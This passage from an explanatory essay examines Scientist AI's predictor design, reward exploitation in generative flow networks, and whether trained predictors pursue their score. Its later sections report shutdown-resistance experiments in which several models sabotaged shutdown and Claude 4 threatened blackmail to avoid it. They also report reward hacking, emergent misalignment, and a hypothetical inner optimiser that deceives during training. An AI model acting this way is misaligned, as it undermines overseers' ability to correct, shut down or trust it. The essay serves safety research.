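The best policy then picks each object with probability proportional to R^(1/λ). With rewards of 3 and 1, it picks the larger reward 75% of the time when λ is 1, 90% when λ is 1/2, and almost always when λ is close to zero. A proportional sampler and a maximiser therefore differ only in the value of λ. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that adjusting a similar parameter, called the temperature, can turn a generative flow network into an approximate optimiser.

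Researchers already knew that the two methods were equivalent when each object can be built in only one way, as when a language model writes a text word by word. When an object can be built in several ways, the usual form of entropy-regularised training counts it once for each way, which produces the 40% error in the bad-loans example. Earlier work had therefore concluded that the two methods are not equivalent then.

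Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL*, showed that sampling in proportion to R is restored if each step earns the logarithm of its backward probability and the finished object earns log R. In the bad-loans example, each order then has a weight of one half, for a total of 1. They also found that standard entropy-regularised algorithms could match or outperform methods designed for generative flow networks.

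The correspondence extends to individual algorithms. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) describes similarities between trajectory balance and policy-gradient methods. *Random Policy Evaluation Uncovers Policies of Generative Flow Networks* (2024) says these connections hold only for the entropy-regularised objective, which differs from that of standard reinforcement learning.

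Developers therefore cannot claim that a generative flow network is safe because it has nothing to do with reinforcement learning. But its equivalence to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning doesn't show that the network has a goal either. Any set of positive probabilities is the best policy for some entropy-regularised objective, such as one whose rewards are the logarithms of those probabilities. A loaded coin that lands heads 75% of the time maximises such an objective, though it has no goal.

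The two kinds of training can still differ in what they reward when developers compare several versions of the network. With λ at 1, the highest possible value of the entropy-regularised objective is log Z, which is 1.39 for a total reward of 4 and 4.61 for a total of 100. Keeping the version with the highest value would favour one that had found a way to inflate its rewards. The lowest possible trajectory balance loss is zero in both cases, so inflating the rewards brings no such advantage. (Once a corrupting option is available, though, both kinds of training lead the network to pick it 96% of the time.)

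### Where the reward comes from

How much a sampler can exploit its reward depends on how the developers calculate it. The safest way is to use a fixed dataset, as in Scientist AI's training. An explanation of the bank's troubles is then only a piece of text that a program grades, though the developers would still have to make sure the text could not exploit a bug in the program.

For complicated explanations, however, the exact likelihood is also too hard to calculate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* expects a second neural network, which answers questions about the world, to estimate it, sometimes wrongly. The paper argues that this network will tend to underestimate the likelihood of theories that require a lot of computation, which is why the system would use chemistry rather than quantum physics to explain large molecules. If the network instead overestimates an explanation's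 likelihood, the sampler learns to propose that explanation more often. This can happen even if no one intends it and the sampler does not represent the fact that a second network is grading it.

A reward based on later events would bring back the influence incentive. Suppose the newspaper prints the sampler's explanation, and the reward is the probability that the explanation gave to what happened to the bank. Three equally simple explanations imply a 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 chance of a run, and each proves accurate if printed. Trajectory balance uses logarithms, so the trained sampler's probabilities depend on the average logarithm of each explanation's reward. It would print the 0.1 and 0.9 explanations about 37% of the time each and the 0.5 explanation about 26%. A maximiser would never print the 0.5 explanation, so sampling weakens the preference for predictable outcomes but doesn't remove it.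 Scientist AI's rule of consequence invariance forbids this kind of reward.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* raises a related worry that sampling plans that are likely to succeed might resemble maximising reward, even without a reward for real outcomes. Suppose 99% of the plans people would suggest for saving a bank are cautious and 1% are drastic, and that drastic plans work 90% of the time. If cautious plans work half the time, only about 2% of successful plans are drastic. If cautious plans work once in 1,000 attempts, about 90% of successful plans are drastic. Asking for a successful plan therefore favours drastic plans more as the goal gets harder. The paper proposes using Scientist AI to estimate the risk of harm and reject dangerous plans.

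### Experiments with language models

*Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) tested this kind of training on a language model with 6 billion parameters. It treats the reasoning between a question and its answer as a hidden explanation the model has to infer. The reward for a chain of reasoning is the joint probability a language model assigns to the question, the reasoning and the answer.

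With only 10 labelled examples, this training improved accuracy at classifying sentences as subjective or objective by 10.9 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning. On integer arithmetic with 50 demonstrations, it outperformed both ordinary fine-tuning and PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, by 63%. The trained models also produced varied reasoning chains, so combining the answers from several chains helped, which it would not have done if a model had always produced the same chain.

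These results suggest that proportional sampling is useful in practice, but they are weaker evidence that it resists exploitation. The reward came from a learned model, and a chain of reasoning could earn a high reward by making the correct answer look likely for a bad reason. Better answers on new questions suggest that this wasn't a serious problem in these tasks, but a stronger sampler might find errors in the reward that this one missed.

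Scientist AI would also have to sample much larger explanations. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, researchers had so far used these methods only to infer theories in specific domains, and the descriptions of those theories were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

### The Explainer and the Predictor

In the 2026 design, a network called the Explainer proposes explanations. Bengio and colleagues describe what it should do but don't specify a loss for it, so developers could train it as a generative flow network or in some other way.

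The Explainer only chooses which statements to consider, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. Suppose the newspaper asks whether the bank will suffer a run, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the bank is hiding losses". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.3, and puts the chance of a run at 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The combined answer is

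0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38

For harder questions, the Explainer can propose several sets of statements, and the system averages the resulting answers. The statements can also help train the Predictor to estimate facts that aren't stated directly in any record.

The Explainer's choice would make no difference to the answer if the Predictor's probabilities were perfectly consistent, but in practice they won't be. Suppose the Explainer instead proposes "the auditors approved the accounts", which the Predictor considers 90% likely. If the Predictor puts the chance of a run at 0.1 with approval and 0.5 without it, the answer is 0.14. An Explainer could therefore change the forecast by choosing what to mention.

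This makes the Explainer's reward important. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests training a generative flow network to find short explanations that reduce the uncertainty of an answer. Such a network would favour the statement about the auditors because 0.14 is a more confident forecast than 0.38, even if 0.38 is more accurate. Proper scoring rules create a similar preference among self-fulfilling forecasts, but here the network makes the forecast more confident without changing the bank.

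Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor's loss penalises inconsistent probabilities, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should raise the loss. This would help if training compared the Predictor's answer given the explanation with its answer when asked directly. But if the Explainer always mentioned the auditors and never the hidden losses, and the Predictor answered 0.14 both times, there would be no inconsistency to penalise. Only records of actual bank runs, which are rare, could reveal the error.

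One requirement in the design makes this kind of neglect less likely. When a record says somebody made a claim, such as that the bank is hiding losses, the Explainer must include the claim itself among its proposed statements. However, the Explainer doesn't have to mention the losses when the newspaper later asks about a run on the bank.

The two networks could also come to use a statement in an unintended sense. For example, "The accounts are sound" might mean only that they would pass an audit. Bengio and colleagues expect training to discourage this, because a statement with a hidden meaning would fit poorly with its paraphrases, its translations and related measurements. They treat this as an assumption that developers should test, for instance by checking whether the Predictor answers consistently when they reword or translate a question.

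Bengio and colleagues also accept that a process hidden in the Predictor's weights might produce coherent explanations while distorting the answers that matter for safety. The Explainer offers limited protection against this, because the Predictor judges the statements itself. They argue that such a process would either show up in the explanations or require one of the harmful predictors they consider rare.

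## Would a trained predictor pursue its own score?

A network with excellent scores might only be computing estimates, or it might be trying to score well. In the second case, it would cause a panic or avoid a shutdown whenever that improved its score. Researchers disagree about which kind training tends to produce, and most of the relevant experiments have tested agents rather than predictors.

### Reward as a signal and reward as a goal

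In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputes the common expectation that a very capable system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over doing the task when it can't have both. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimiser would take the reward and go without the pizza. An agent can meet this definition even if nothing inside it explicitly represents reward.

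Turner argues that reward shapes the network during training, and that the network need not come to value it. Suppose reinforcement learning on published forecasts has taught the newspaper's predictor to report 1 whenever depositors are nervous. Training could create this habit by strengthening whatever made the network give high numbers, without the network representing its score. Such a predictor would keep causing panics after the developers stopped scoring it, but it would have no reason to tamper with the scoring program. A predictor that wanted a high score would tamper with the program if it could, and would lose its reason for causing panics once it learned that the scoring had stopped. Turner's view is therefore more reassuring about tampering than about a predictor's influence on events.

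He later added that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which do not plan using a model of the world. An agent that plans, such as the boxed agent of Cohen and colleagues, picks whichever action it expects to earn the most reward, so reward is its goal by design. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern has argued against Turner that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The post asks readers for proofs or experiments that would show which algorithms these are.

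A predictor that wanted a high score would not necessarily resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen while it is running, and presses the button itself if it prefers what follows a shutdown. A predictor that wanted the highest total Brier score, with a zero for every missed month, would therefore press the button. Thorstad notes that preferences can also depend on what people ask for, as when his dog wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

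### Goals that the score never named

A different worry is that training might produce a learned, or inner, optimiser with a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues take this worry from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and others. For instance, a network might learn to plan in order to forecast a complicated bank, and its developers would see only that its forecasts of past runs were accurate.

In the most worrying version, the network has a goal it can achieve only after deployment, and it forecasts accurately during training so that the developers will deploy it. Its loss would be as low as that of an accurate network without such a goal. It would also have a reason to avoid being switched off, even though its training scores never rewarded it for doing so.

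Thorstad questions how far this reasoning goes. Staying in operation helps with many goals taken one at a time, but a system may have several, and some of them, such as respect for people's preferences, may count against resisting shutdown. Before concluding that a system will resist, we would need to know all of its goals and how much weight each has, and we know neither for a network that picked up its goals by accident.

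### Would the forecast change if its effects changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A mouse that has learned to go right for cheese would learn to go left if an experimenter started putting the cheese there. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

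Whether a system counts as an agent depends on whether we include the process that made it. An existing thermostat would not adjust if its heater began to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known that it would. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen network it produces.

Suppose depositors who used to panic at alarming forecasts start to ignore them. If the developers train only on records from before the newspaper published any forecasts, neither the records nor the network's forecasts change. Training would still adapt to a change in the scoring, and under the linear rule, for example, it would teach the network to exaggerate. In this sense the training process aims at a good score, but not at any particular future for the bank.

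With live outcomes, the forecasts do change, but that alone doesn't show that anything is steering the bank. If depositors' new reaction changes how often runs occur, even plain retraining, which gives no credit for influence, will track the outcomes. To test for steering, the newspaper would need a change that leaves the accurate forecast the same. The straight-line example allows this, since its accurate forecast is 0.6 at every slope. As the slope rises from 0 to 0.25 and then 0.5, repeated retraining still settles at 0.6, but reinforcement learning moves from 0.6 to 0.65 and then to 1, a shift that tracking the accurate forecast cannot explain.

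A frozen network cannot learn about such a change from later outcomes, but a language model could read about it in the question. The newspaper could describe three imaginary banks that differ only in slope and ask the deployed predictor what it would publish about each. If it answered 0.6 every time, that would be some evidence that it wasn't pursuing its score. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, so the result would not be proof.

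Kenton and colleagues also show how a predictor can be part of a system that tries to influence the world. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the critic predicts the reward for each possible action and is penalised for its squared error. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest. A diagram that treats only the critic as a decision-maker implies that the system isn't trying to influence the world, when the two components together are. A central bank that always chose the option with the best forecast would play the actor's part, so testing the predictor alone would not be enough.

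### A bound on the chance of a dangerous predictor

Bengio and colleagues bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, whether because of a hidden goal or for some other reason. They do not claim that a hidden goal is impossible. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it, even behind the Scaffold's safety check, would raise the log-odds of a named harm by more than a set threshold, compared with withholding every answer. One such harm is that the system makes it harder for people to inspect, retrain or shut it down.

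The bound sorts predictors into bands with similar losses. Let *R* be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band among randomly initialised networks, before training. Training might happen to favour dangerous predictors within a band, and *C* is a limit on how many times larger it can make their share. Theorem 5.26 states that at every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

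After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most *C* × *R*, so the average over all the bands is also at most *C* × *R*. The numbers in this table are invented, with *C* set to 20.

| Loss | Dangerous before training, per million | Most after training, per million | Trained predictors in this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 40 | 0% |
| Medium | 5 | 100 | 10% |
| Low | 1 | 20 | 90% |

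Here *R* is 5 in a million, so by the theorem the probability is at most 100 in a million. Weighting each band by the share of trained predictors in it gives a tighter limit of 28 in a million. If *C* were 200,000, the theorem's limit would be 1, which would be no use to the newspaper.

The theorem requires only that *C* be finite, so the safety case depends on how small the two quantities are. Nobody has measured either one, and Bengio and colleagues accept that neither is directly computable in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Such a search could refute the claim that *R* is small if it found many of them, but it could not prove the claim. The low-loss band is the most important and also the hardest to check, because a randomly initialised network almost never forecasts well.

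Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong safety judgements per user, or 10,000 in total. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They note that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

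But if learned optimisers are a real danger, the errors will be far from independent. A single harmful goal could produce all 10,000, and *R* would then depend on how many low-loss networks have such a goal. The paper's appendix includes a related concession, that dangerous predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors come from changes to the network that barely affect its loss.

The argument that *C* is small relies on consequence invariance. Since no training signal favours dangerous predictors, training could concentrate on them only through accidental correlations, for instance with the size of their gradients. This argument is plausible, but it is not based on measurements.

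Bengio and colleagues give a simpler result that does not rely on the assumption about *C*. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and it is then safe if the posterior would be safe behind the same check. This result gives little assurance about a Predictor still some way from the posterior, as real ones will be.

### Shutdown tests on language models

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading language models a list of maths problems. Each model had to run a command to get the next problem, and partway through the list it learned that running the command again would shut it down. By Thorstad's account, the three most capable of these models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown and answered further questions between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and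 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction took priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) explains the resistance as a result of confusing instructions. DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 episodes for each version. The team counted anything except running the command at once as non-compliance, even looking at a file first, so the low figure in the first row doesn't mean that the model usually sabotaged the shutdown.

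| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions mention only the maths problems | 7% |
| Instructions also warn of a possible shutdown and require compliance | 84% |
| Instructions also put shutdown ahead of everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied fully, over 500 episodes each. Clearer instructions from Palisade Research, which devised the original test, worked less well even in Google DeepMind's environment, so small differences in wording evidently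 matter.

In the comments, one reader objected that a model that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its task is already reasoning in the dangerous way, but for now gives more weight to explicit instructions. The reader added that developers could not write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. One of the investigators replied that the results fit a narrow explanation, that the model resists shutdown because it would stop this particular task, and are no longer evidence of a general drive to survive. The reader saw little difference, since a model would only have to think harder to notice that staying on helps with most tasks.

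Thorstad adds that the original test involved no significant harm, covered a single task, and found persistent resistance mainly in one of thirteen models.

Both sides say the models resisted because a shutdown would interrupt unfinished work. A predictor that has already submitted its forecast has no unfinished work, and resembles Gemini in the last row of the table. A forecasting agent that spends hours searching the web before it answers is closer to the first row.

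### What follows from learned cheating

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, studied language models that learned to do this on coding tasks from the company's own training. Models that discovered the hacks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings, according to the summary of this study by Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*.

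*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a milder outcome. Its model learned some reward hacks and occasionally found new ones in unfamiliar environments, but did not become more broadly misaligned. It mostly just pursued success or reward when they were fairly easy to get. Anthropic's experiment also included training on synthetic documents, which may account for part of the difference.

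In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that agents that broke out of a security test seemed mainly concerned with their score on the test.

These results make it harder to dismiss the idea that a trained system might pursue its score. However, a model can learn a hack as another way to complete a task without being a reward optimiser in Turner's sense. The systems were also trained to act over many steps, and they could change files and exploit tests. A predictor that gives one probability about a settled event has far fewer opportunities to hack its score. Its nearest equivalent might be finding the outcome in a search result that the developers forgot to hide. None of these experiments tested a system whose only output was a forecast, so they are weak evidence about how such a system would behave.

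### Self-preservation copied from text

Language models may also pick up self-preservation from human writing, as Bengio and colleagues suggest. If many stories describe a machine that fights to stay switched on, a good text predictor should continue a new story in the same way. The logarithmic score rewards this continuation because it accurately forecasts what a person would write. The text becomes dangerous when someone connects it to software that carries out the actions it describes.

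An Anthropic test described by Thorstad may be an example. Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model could have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since the plot resembles a thriller, but it could also have been protecting its assigned work or trying to survive. We can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

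Training on fixed text can by itself produce bad behaviour. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment* recounts an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), who trained language models to reproduce insecure code. The models then asserted that humans should be enslaved and gave malicious advice. This was supervised training, in which the text was already written and the models could gain nothing by influencing anyone. A system that learns to imitate what it reads can therefore be harmful even if it is trained with a proper score on a fixed dataset.

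The newspaper could test whether its predictor is imitating text or responding to an incentive by changing the score it records for an interruption and retraining. If the score is responsible, a predictor that receives zero for each interruption should learn to avoid interruptions under the quadratic rule and to invite them under the Brier rule. If the predictor is imitating text, switching rules should make little difference, and its behaviour should depend more on the wording of the question, such as whether it describes the predictor as a calculator or as an assistant about to lose its job.
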